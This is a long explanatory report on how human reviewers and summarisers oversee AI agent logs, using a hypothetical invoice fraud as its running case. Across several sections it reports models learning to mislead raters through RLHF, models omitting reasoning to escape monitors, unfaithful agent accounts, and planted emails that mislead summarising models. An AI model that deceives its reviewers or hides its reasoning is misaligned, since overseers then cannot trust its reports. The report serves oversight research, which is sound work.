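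Some participants saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short argument for the law questions. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% when an explanation was added. Explanations did not significantly improve scores over the answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

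The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognize the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and so learned to rely on it less.

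The arguments for the law questions closely resemble an agent's account. The researchers shortened a preparation book's explanation of each right answer, then wrote an equally concise and logical-sounding argument for every wrong answer. Participants therefore saw a plausible argument whichever answer the AI recommended. A language model can likewise write a fluent reason for almost any action it takes.

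Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people form a general impression of whether the AI is competent and rarely assess each explanation on its merits. In their account, the mere presence of explanations improves that impression. If they are right, a better-written explanation may not help unless something makes people think about it.

In one study, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient, correctly 75% of the time, and explained its suggestion. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others were given one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which they made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

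| What participants saw | Right on all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion and explanation with forced thinking | 57% | 27% | 48% |

With the suggestion and explanation, people did better overall but much worse on the questions that the AI got wrong. They answered only 8% of those questions correctly, no better than the 10% expected from guessing. A firm that scored its reviewers by overall accuracy would conclude that the suggestion and explanation had made them better.

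The three designs that forced people to think recovered a little under half of what people had lost on the wrong suggestions. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people choose first. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater on average for people who enjoy mental effort. Every participant who received a suggestion also received an explanation, so the drop from 49% to 8% may be due mainly to the suggestion rather than the explanation.

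A firm could try the same idea by hiding the agent's explanation until the reviewer has provisionally judged the logged actions. At step 9, she would see an email with new bank details and then a change of bank account, before reading the agent's claim that Northgate "has moved banks". This would cost the firm little, but she might resent it, as some participants apparently did.

### Who is better at the task

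*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor the type of participant made a significant difference.

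Relative skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI at the task, people and AI together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore advice about it.

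This favours reviewers who know the business. An accounts-payable manager who knows how a change of bank details should happen is like the people classifying birds, and she may get some use from the agent's reasons. If she has to judge whether the agent queried the right database, she is more like the people judging hotel reviews.

The average effect of explanations is less informative because it combines good and bad explanations. The results also varied widely between experiments, and all of them predate today's agents. Newer work with agents is at least consistent with these results. In the 2026 experiment on finished web searches described earlier, an interface that linked claims to evidence did not change the hit rate and made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

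### When checking costs less than doing the task

Some explanations do help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) attribute the difference to effort. People have a reason to use an explanation if checking the answer with it takes less effort than doing the task themselves. Otherwise, it is easiest to accept the answer without checking it. Fok and Weld (2023) draw a similar conclusion from the many conflicting studies in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the answer is correct, and that setting out the AI's reasoning does not in itself achieve this.

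Their theory fits the experiments above. The apartment formula let people check the model's arithmetic, but not whether the price was right. A reader given an argument for one answer to a law question still has to examine the other three.

Suppose an agent goes through 200 invoices and reports that a supplier has billed twice for one delivery. A reviewer might need all afternoon to find the duplicate herself, but if the agent names the two invoices, she can compare them in a minute, and a false report will be obvious. If the agent instead reports that it found no duplicates, no explanation lets her check the claim quickly, because she would have to search all 200 invoices to know that it had missed nothing.

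A good explanation can therefore make it easy to confirm that something exists, but rarely that nothing is missing. An agent's final answer is often a claim of the second kind. For example, "Supplier records are up to date" implies that no record is wrong. Fok and Weld believe that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes verification easy.

A quick check also has to seem worthwhile to the reviewer. If one run in 500 is bad and each bad run costs 48,000 dollars, the firm loses an average of 96 dollars per run, which would easily justify a ten-minute phone call for each one. But the reviewer doesn't bear that loss, and 499 of her 500 calls would find nothing wrong. When checks vary in difficulty, people may also choose the easy ones, as participants in the web-search experiment did.

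### Readers with and without technical training

Most participants in these studies were online workers with no stake in the result. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) examined the role of technical background by comparing 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who knew nothing about programming or AI. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced each move, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the software's estimates of how good each possible move was.

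Participants in both groups read too much into the numbers. The students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet rated it more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to find faults, although the numbers did not show why the software preferred a move. Some of the people without training thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand it.

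The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall. Its reasons came from a separate language system, which the researchers had built to produce remarks a person might plausibly make while taking the same action. The robot's software chose its moves by comparing numbers, and the remarks played no part in the choice.

Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions, so their results do not show which group would catch more mistakes, and the students were not yet practising engineers. But the study gives little reason to think that training in AI protects people from misplaced trust. The training seems to have changed what they trusted and why. A clear sentence that confirms what the agent did may reassure a compliance officer, and a confidence score may reassure an engineer who has guessed what it means.

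The participants who most resemble compliance officers were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany, recruited for an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers within a time limit or decided how much of a loan to repay.

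A third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both. An on-screen table showed how much each characteristic raised or lowered an applicant's grade, so participants using the generic AI could see a plus beside "male" and a minus beside "female". The researchers also warned these participants that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

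The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. According to the Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not following it blindly. Some may have noticed the bias and accepted it because they earned more if their chosen applicants performed well, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately (about 91%, compared with 85%). The experiment therefore does not show that they missed the bias. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness,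 and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

People therefore got the relevant fact from the explanation but no guidance on what to do about it. A compliance officer with a rule against using gender might have acted differently after seeing the same table. Gaudeul and colleagues did not test the AI without the table, so the explanations may have helped a little.

### The agent's account as an explanation

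An agent's account can misdescribe the model that wrote it. This was not a risk with the apartment formula, because the formula was itself the model.

Much of an agent's account is its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts or answers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates several properties of this reasoning. Legibility means that a person can read and follow it. Coverage means that the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its output. Faithfulness means that the text reflects the reasoning the model actually used.

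At step 9, the agent wrote that Northgate had moved banks and that it was updating the record so that the payment would arrive. This explanation is legible, but its coverage is poor because it omits that the only evidence was one unconfirmed email. Readers also can't tell from the explanation whether it is faithful. The model may have changed the bank details because of the email. Or it may have changed them because its instructions were to keep supplier records up to date, and then written a suitable reason.

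A reviewer without technical training can judge legibility by reading the record. If she knows the business, she can often judge coverage by listing what a careful employee would have considered and looking for what is missing. She can't establish faithfulness from the record. A specialist could investigate it by running the agent again with the email removed or altered, though one run might not be conclusive.

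An account can faithfully report the model's reasoning and still be false. If the model did treat the email as genuine, its sentence accurately reports a mistaken belief, and the money still goes to the fraudster. A reviewer should therefore treat the account as a list of claims to check against the logged actions and the world outside the record. For example, a reviewer can test the claim "Northgate has moved banks" with a phone call, whatever led the model to write it.

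### Training that rewarded persuasion

Training may also make an agent's account more convincing than its accuracy warrants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those rated highly. If the raters sometimes approve wrong answers, the model can earn high ratings by being persuasive.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models that answered questions and wrote programs. When the training reward measured correctness imperfectly, the models learned to exploit people's weaknesses and persuade them even when the answer was wrong, without being instructed to mislead anyone.

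To test whether the imperfect reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models that were rewarded only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, training did not improve the explanations. People generally found them unconvincing and tended to answer that they were unsure.

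Approval was therefore a poor guide to accuracy, whether reviewers approved a run or rejected it. If the manufacturer compared two agents by how often its reviewers approved their runs, it might choose the worse agent because that agent wrote better reasons. The experiment also lends some support to Mitchell and colleagues' prediction of a feedback loop in agents trained on approvals.

Those models are now old, and developers have since relied more on other kinds of reinforcement learning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that as these methods move training further from text written by people, the reasoning may become harder to read. It adds that scoring the reasoning directly may make it safer, but also less faithful to how the model reaches its decisions.

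A model's visible reasoning can change even if nobody scores it. When developers reward final answers for looking good, they may also alter the reasoning, because the same parts of the model often produce both. If developers use the reasoning to find and repair flaws in training, they may also gradually favour models whose reasoning reveals less, over several generations of models. In 2025 these were mostly predictions.

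### Reasoning that never reaches the record

More recent tests suggest that some of the decline has begun. In May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that existing ways of overseeing AI largely worked well. It cautioned that they depended on features of current systems, including reasoning in text, that might not last, and described more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. By December, the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), had found that many of these features were weakening, some faster than expected.

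According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take such a student about six minutes. Both times estimate the problems' difficulty, not how long the models took.

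Deciding to believe an email takes a person a few seconds. If the result from mathematics carries over to office work, a current model could make every decision in the invoice run without recording any reasons. It would probably still record some, but a reviewer could not assume they covered everything that affected the outcome.

The institute's researchers also asked models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty doing it consistently when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网, all these tests used explicit instructions, and the institute gave no figures on how often models omit things in ordinary use. The results show that models can omit content when told to, but give little evidence of how often this ability affects the records that firms keep.

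They also offer little direct evidence about human reviewers. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the usual monitor is another AI agent, which reads the first agent's actions and reasoning and can stop it before it does harm. Nobody has measured how much worse a compliance officer's verdicts would be if the written reasoning became less complete.

The effect probably depends on how she uses it. If the agent had written at step 9 that it could find no phone confirmation but would change the account anyway, she would have an excellent reason to flag the run. Such an admission is useful even if the rest of the agent's explanation is incomplete. Finding no admission is much weaker evidence that the run was sound, and it becomes weaker as models write down less of what they work out.

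## Ways to shorten a long record without hiding risk

A reviewer can read all 14 steps of the invoice run, but many records are far longer. Some that METR's investigators received would have taken a person about 100 hours each. Reviewers of such records will mostly read summaries. The agent's own final summary may be wrong or incomplete, so the firm needs another way to produce summaries.

Summaries leave out most of the steps. Both people and language models tend to keep the steps that explain how the agent completed the task and drop those that look like housekeeping, even though these can be risky. Step 9, the change to Northgate's bank account, was a single successful call that did no harm until the payment at step 12. A summariser that judges each step separately may therefore drop step 9, and the reader will not know it is missing.

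Real agents take harmful steps that look just as minor. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to set up a computer account with restricted access. While editing the settings for remote logins, it allowed password logins across the whole system, which made the computer easier to attack. A summary could truthfully reduce this to "configured remote access".

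### Three summaries of the invoice run

The table shows how three kinds of summary might present the Northgate fraud.

| Summary | What the reviewer sees first |
|---|---|
| Narrative | "The agent matched both invoices due this week with their purchase orders and delivery notes, updated a supplier's record and paid a total of 49,150 dollars. Every step succeeded." |
| Layered summary | "Dale Office Supplies: matched and paid, 1,150 dollars. Northgate Packaging: matched and paid, 48,000 dollars. Supplier records: 1 update." Clicking on the update opens step 9, with both account numbers. |
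| List of changes and permissions used | "1. Changed Northgate's bank account from one ending 2207 to one ending 8841 (permission to edit suppliers). Source: one email. Phone confirmation: none on file. 2. Paid 48,000 dollars to the new account (permission to make payments). 3. Paid Dale 1,150 dollars. 4. Marked two invoices as paid." |

Every statement in the narrative is true, but nobody could detect the fraud from it. The layered summary puts the evidence one click away, under a label that gives reviewers little reason to open it, and only those who open it could find the fraud. Changing the label to "Bank accounts: 1 change" would probably help more than any other change to the screen.

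The list puts the change first and shows that the phone call is missing. This works only because someone decided in advance that a change of bank details needs a confirmation, and connected the software to the staff call log. The list is worse than the other two for some purposes. It doesn't mention the delivery notes, so a reviewer looking for payments for undelivered goods would have to open the full record.

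### Summaries of summaries

When there are too many runs to summarise on one page, software can summarise the summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, early 2025) describes how Anthropic used this method to look for misuse of a model that operates computers.

A language model first summarizes each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and any real-world effects. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports the pattern of use and any possible harm. It cites representative interactions so that a person can open them, and assigns a level of harm that helps decide which reports people review.

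Reviewers who read several interactions together can find harm that they couldn't see in any single one. An agent that clicks a button on a website may be testing the site or may be part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Similarly, the manufacturer could learn that its agent had switched three suppliers to the same new bank account in one week, although each change looked routine by itself.

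However, a harmful step now reaches the reviewer only if both rounds of shortening keep it. If each round kept 90% of the harmful steps it received, only 81% would reach the reviewer.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-round summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm, counting those with minor defects. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the second-round reports is harder to measure because they contain more inference.

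The 98% also doesn't measure how often harmful steps stay in the summary, because a summariser could drop every such step and still score highly if they were rare. Harm was probably less rare in Anthropic's sample, which included deliberate misuse by its own testers, but a separate figure for harmful interactions would have been more informative.

The reviewers began with the second-round report. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. This helps avoid punishing an innocent user, because the random sample shows whether the cited interactions are typical. But it doesn't help when the report wrongly looks harmless, because then nobody reads the original interactions.

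### Layers and links to the raw steps

A layered display keeps the whole record and lets the reviewer move between an overview and the details. *AgentGUI* offers four views of a run: a feed of the agent's actions, a timeline of how long each activity took, a list of the commands it ran, and a technical log for finding faults. Eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as which files the agent had produced. They averaged 90 seconds per question with the layered display and 145 seconds with an ordinary viewer that held the same kinds of information. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with the layered display and 80% with the ordinary viewer, although one participant's score of 50% with the ordinary viewer accounts for some of that gap.

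Participants knew from the questions what to look for, and the quiz included guidance on where to find it. A reviewer of the invoice run has to think of asking about bank accounts without being prompted. The result suggests that layers help people confirm a suspicion quickly, but it doesn't show that layers lead them to suspect the right things.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software intended to make an agent's choices more visible. It draws a long research run as a tree, with branches for what the agent pursued, postponed and ruled out, and links each branch to the papers and results it produced. Fourteen researchers each spent 20 minutes reviewing one run with the tree and 20 minutes reviewing another with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. The runs had lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items.

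Participants gave the tree a median rating of 6.0 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the chat window. Their workload ratings were also lower with the tree, at 8.8 compared with 12.0 on a scale from 0 to 20. The chat window contained the same rejected options, but people often missed them in the long sequence of messages. Reviewers can therefore miss a fact that is in the record if its position makes it hard to see.

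Suh and colleagues collected these ratings but did not measure whether anyone caught a mistake. Some participants found the two displays equally useful for judging whether the findings answered their research question. Such ratings deserve caution because a display can make people more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with their list of requirements and assumptions.

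### Graphs that link claims to evidence

A reviewer often starts with the agent's final answer and wants to know what supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents software that shows this support as a graph. Ordinary code first copies the record and divides it into entries that link back to the original. A language model then groups the entries into units of work, such as a command and its result, and groups those units into phases, such as inspecting, carrying out the task and checking. It also draws labelled arrows between them to show, for example, that an action produced a file, a test checked a change, or a result supports a claim.

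For the invoice run, a reviewer could select the claim "Supplier records are up to date". One arrow would lead to step 10, where the agent read Northgate's record back, and others would lead from there to the change at step 9 and the email at step 8. She would see within a minute that the claim depended on one email.

This route works only if the agent made the claim. If its final answer had mentioned only the two payments, she would have had to start from the 48,000 dollars and follow the arrows back to the account number. She also depends on the model's labels. It could mark the email as supporting the change. That would accurately describe how the agent behaved, but a hurried reader might think it meant the change was justified. Kim and colleagues warn that the groups and arrows are interpretations that can be incomplete or wrong, so their display keeps the original entries available.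 They demonstrated the software on two sessions, a data analysis and a programming task, and did not test it with reviewers.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, avoided one source of error by building their graph with fixed procedures and no language model. They then gave the graph to AI monitors. In one test, the monitors read 100 real programming sessions, each up to the point where the user objected to one of the agent's decisions, and had to identify that decision and the evidence for it.

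The right evidence was much harder to find in longer sessions. Averaged over three models, the monitors cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but only 42% of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points, but the monitors still found none of the right evidence in nearly half of them. Finding the evidence also didn't always improve their understanding of the decision. Nobody has tested the graph with human reviewers, but these results matter to them because a summary written by a similar model could leave out the same evidence.

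### Explanations built from the logged steps

The simplest way to get a readable explanation is to give a language model the whole record and ask what happened. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a slower method designed for readers without technical training.

Their software puts the record into a standard form that separates what the agent wrote, including the details it typed into tool calls, from what the tools returned. A language model divides the user's request into requirements. For each step, it then proposes which requirements the agent seems to treat as settled and cites the logged items that support this. Fixed rules remove any citation to an item that doesn't exist or is of the wrong kind, and label each requirement by whether the agent's behaviour matches the evidence. A model then writes the explanation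 using only the resulting report.

People compared explanations with the original records for runs in which agents had answered research questions. They judged 12 of the 26 explanations written directly from the record (46%) unfaithful, compared with none of the 32 written from the structured report, though some of those may have been only partly faithful. The direct method also failed to produce an explanation for 18% of the full set of 548 records, mostly the longer ones, despite up to 20 attempts. Every explanation came from a lightweight model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a stronger one would probably do better.

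The unfaithful explanations would have been hard to spot without the record. People rated 73% of the direct explanations as adequately complete, even though nearly half misrepresented the run.

The structured method might still miss the fault in the invoice run, because it takes its requirements from the user's request and the clerk didn't mention confirming bank details. Even if the firm added that requirement, the agent's own phrase "confirmed by supplier" could count as evidence that it was met. Vineis and colleagues call a requirement supported only by evidence from the agent "self grounded" and include it among the cases in which behaviour and evidence agree. That is reasonable for a calculation the agent has done, but the firm should treat the label as a warning when the claim is about a phone call.

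### Which actions to put first

The order of a list of important actions matters because reviewers may stop before the end. A designer could rank actions by how hard they are to reverse, how much money they involve, what data they expose, or how far they depart from the request. Each ranking works for some faults, but two of them fail on the Northgate fraud.

Jones and colleagues rate the severity of harm largely by how reversible it is. Harm is "low" if someone can easily undo it, "high" if the change is difficult to reverse, and "critical" if it causes irreversible damage, loss of data or a compromised system. Step 9 looks minor on this scale because anyone with access can change the account number back. It also looks minor if steps are ranked by money, because the change itself moved none. Both rankings would put the $48,000 payment first, so the reviewer would look at the right transaction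 but see nothing wrong with it.

Selecting actions that depart from the request works better here. The clerk asked the agent to pay invoices, and changing where a supplier gets its money is a different kind of action. However, the system's instruction to keep supplier records up to date might lead the software to treat the change as part of the job. Records of data access can reveal other faults. If an agent opened the payroll file unnecessarily, a list of changes would omit it because opening a file changes nothing.

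The software could instead rank an action by what later depended on it. The first line for the invoice run would then combine two steps that look harmless separately: "Paid 48,000 dollars to an account that the agent had changed three steps earlier, based on one email."

An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows how to test this idea. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each used one of four displays to decide whether to approve or refuse 12 actions proposed by an agent. Two of the displays contained the same facts, but one listed the agent's earlier actions by time and the other linked them to show their cumulative consequences. A difference between those two groups' decisions therefore points to how the displays organised the facts.

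### How summaries go wrong

A reviewer who relies on a summary should know what kinds of error to expect. One is invention, where the summary includes a step that never happened. Jones and colleagues had one language model summarise runs from screenshots and the agent's actions, and another read the summaries to decide whether the agent had done harm. Three researchers checked 166 runs that the software had flagged and found by majority vote that 34 of the flags were wrong. In 11 of those 34, or about 7% of the 166, at least one researcher found that the harmful action in the summary had not taken place. Invention mostly wastes time if the reviewer can open the record, but a manager who sees only the summary might suspend an agent for something it didn't do.

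Omission is more dangerous and harder to count. The researchers also checked 50 runs that the software had passed as harmless, and found harm in one. With so few runs checked, the true share of passed runs that were harmful could be as high as about 11%. That share also doesn't show what fraction of all harmful runs the software missed. If 2% of 1,000 passed runs were harmful, the software would have missed 20, which is about 4% of all harmful runs if it caught 500 others, but 80% if it caught only five.

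A short summary can also leave out failed attempts, because the finished result usually doesn't need them. In one of the sessions that Kim and colleagues studied, the agent's first script crashed, so it fixed the script and ran it again. That failure was innocent. But suppose the bank had refused the Northgate payment because the name on the new account didn't match, and the agent had edited the name and tried again. "Paid Northgate after resolving a validation error" would make the best evidence of fraud look like competence. A summary should therefore always show when another system refused an action and what the agent did next.

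The remaining error is to repeat the agent's account as if the log had established it. If the agent wrote "confirmed by supplier", a summarising model may report that the supplier confirmed the change. METR's investigators had a related problem when their analysis agents adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. Jones and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing their summariser to check the agent's reasoning against the screenshots and to believe the screenshots where the two differed. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent's tests of its connection to an outside service all passed, but they had reused a stored reply and never contacted the service.

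Ordinary software also makes mistakes in summaries. While evaluating AI agents that check websites for accessibility, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues found that a summary spreadsheet disagreed with a checking program's raw output on 12 of 250 results (*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, 2026). They were able to go back to the raw output only because they had kept it.

A firm could have a second model check the summaries, but the model that Vineis and colleagues used as a judge was much too generous. People gave a poor overall rating to 18 of 23 explanations written directly from the record, and the judge agreed on only three of those 18. It was better at spotting unfaithful explanations when it could compare them with the structured report, finding 14 of the 16 that people had identified. A checker evidently needs a reliable account of the events to compare with the text.

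The three researchers who reviewed the flagged runs all agreed in 95% of cases on whether the described action had happened, but in only 81% on whether it was harmful. An auditor with no technical training could therefore probably help check whether a summary matches a readable record, even if someone else needs to judge harm.

### A two-stage test

None of these designs comes with a measurement of how many harmful steps reviewers catch with it. A firm can measure this for any kind of summary with a two-stage seeded test.

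The tester first plants bad steps of known severity in copies of real records, then runs the summariser on each copy. Someone who knows what the tester planted checks whether the summary still reports it. The standard has to be strict and fixed beforehand. If the planted step changed Northgate's bank account, a summary that says "changed Northgate's bank account" should pass, but one that says only "updated a supplier's record" should fail. Reviewers who don't know about the planted steps then judge the runs from the summaries. They should also see summaries of unaltered records, so that the tester can measure false alarms and invented steps.

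Reviewers can catch only the planted steps that survive shortening. If 80% survive and reviewers flag 60% of those, they catch 48% overall. Reviewers may also flag a few runs whose planted step was cut, but those flags don't count because the reviewers couldn't say what was wrong.

Separating the stages shows the firm what to repair. In this example, even perfect reviewers could catch only 80%, so training them alone would not be enough. The average can also hide a serious weakness, as in these invented results for 100 planted steps.

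| Severity of the planted step | Planted | Survived into the summary | Caught by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily reversed | 60 | 54 (90%) | 30 (50% of those planted) |
| Hard to reverse | 40 | 26 (65%) | 18 (45% of those planted) |
| All | 100 | 80 (80%) | 48 (48% of those planted) |

Reviewers recognised severe steps more often than milder ones, catching 18 of the 26 severe steps they saw and 30 of the 54 milder ones. They still missed 22 of the 40 severe steps in total, 14 of them because the summariser had left them out, so the firm should repair the summary first.

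Sun and colleagues built something close to the first stage for software projects. They planted 500 changes in 100 projects, such as replacing an exact comparison of answers with a looser one. Each change passed the project's existing tests but failed a new test written to detect it. AI monitors then had to find and explain the changes. Without the graph, the eight models' average explanation scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 out of 1, so the choice of model alone could decide whether most of the planted changes reached a reviewer.

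A tester could learn more by planting the change of bank details in two copies of the record. The logged actions would be identical, but the agent's account would describe the change as routine in one copy and not mention it in the other. If the summariser left out the change more often from the copy with the reassuring text, it must be relying on the agent's account.

A firm with limited staff might reasonably accept a result of 48% on the two-stage test. The reviewers in the invented firm catch 12 of the 20 bad runs each week if they spend 833 hours reading everything. If a summary takes one minute to read instead of the five needed for a full record, they could cover all 10,000 runs in 167 hours and, at 48%, catch nine or ten bad ones. In the same 167 hours, they could read 2,000 complete records, which would contain about four bad runs, and they would catch two or three. However, if their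 false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, the summaries would produce 499 false flags to investigate instead of about 100.

The calculation leaves out that a summariser may drop the same kind of fault every time, while a random sample of complete records gives every kind some chance of discovery. If the summariser always omits changes to supplier records as routine, a fraudster could repeat the Northgate trick indefinitely. Even a firm that is happy with its summaries should therefore spend some review hours on complete records chosen at random.

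### Fixed rules and summaries that adapt

A firm could avoid some of these omissions with a fixed list of things that every summary must show. For an agent that handles payments, the list might include money leaving the firm, changes to who receives it, deletions, messages to outsiders, access to personal data, new permissions, and any action that another system refused. Ordinary software can find most of these in the tool calls without reading the agent's account, so a well-written excuse can't keep them out of the summary. If the summary doesn't mention bank details, the reviewer can also infer that no logged call that the software's rules recognise changed them.

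That conclusion holds only if the rules cover every tool. When a vendor adds a function with a new name, a rule that matches `update_vendor` will miss it. The safe default is to show an unfamiliar action as unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues similarly mark unrecognised entries in the record instead of silently dropping them.

A language model can flag dangers that nobody foresaw, which fixed rules cannot. Anthropic's summariser had a list of harms and instructions to look for others too, so it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which were not on the list. A language model can also take account of circumstances, since sending a document to an outside lawyer may be routine in one run and a leak in another.

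But a model may judge the same action differently from one run to the next, and outsiders can write some of the text it reads. The fraudster who emailed the agent about Northgate's new bank could also have told any later reader of the email that the firm had already approved the change. Sumers and colleagues kept their summariser's exact instructions secret to reduce the risk of such attacks, but secrecy offers little protection against a sentence that would mislead almost any reader.

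The firm can combine the two approaches by giving the fixed rules priority. Software compiles the required items from the log, and the model can add items or explanations but can't remove or reword the required ones. If the model classifies the change of bank details as harmless, it can add its reason below that item, where the reviewer can compare the reason with the logged email.

Long runs also need a rule for grouping ordinary actions. An agent that makes 200 payments a day would produce a list that nobody reads to the end. The software could combine the ordinary payments into a line such as "197 payments to accounts unchanged for a year, 310,000 dollars in total" and list the other three separately. The definition of "ordinary" determines which payments reviewers don't see individually, so someone has to be responsible for it and review it, as with the exclusions that security teams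 add to their detection rules.

Requiring more items in a shortened record can lead reviewers to catch fewer faults, even when each item is sensible. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted faults they see in a list of five lines, but only 40% in a list of 30. If extra rules lengthened the list from five lines to 30 and raised the share of planted faults kept in the shortened record from 80% to 100%, the overall share caught would fall from 48% to 40%.

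## Experiments in which AI helps a less expert judge

Besides improving the summary, the firm could give the reviewer a second AI system to help her judge the run. It might answer her questions about the record, criticize the agent's work, or argue for and against approving it. Researchers have tried all these kinds of help, mostly on exam questions, short texts and computer programs.

### An assistant that answers questions

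Testing such help is awkward because it is meant for judges who don't know the right answer, but someone has to know it to score them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out a design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which an AI model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants work with the model but without experts, and the researchers then score them against experts or an answer key. A finance manager reviewing an agent's database queries is in much the same position as those participants.

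In one trial, one group answered questions from school, university and professional exams. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it. Both groups could chat with a model that often made mistakes. On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, which scored at most 66% by itself. On the stories, people scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, which scored 67% by itself. Published estimates of expert scores were 90% or more on both tasks.

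These are averages of four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person in each group who had beaten the model without help and so didn't fit the design. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which a reviewer at work rarely does. Even the answers the groups were most confident in were right only 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the stories.

One tactic of the people reading the stories was to ask the model for a quotation that supported its answer, then look for it in the text. This tactic would suit agent records well. A reviewer could ask which logged step shows that Northgate confirmed its new account, and find that none does.

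Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This may be only because harder questions led to longer chats. But participants may also have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That would make them more accurate than either person or model alone, even if nobody detected a mistake. The approach stops improving on the model's own answers once the model knows everything the person does.

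One experiment asked 192 participants two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that they would know few of the answers. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to an AI model. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

More time and the freedom to search the web didn't change this. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers saw an AI's answer to each of 48 questions and then researched it for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions meant to help them check the answer. Freelancers with the list scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and ten people who had no AI help scored 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

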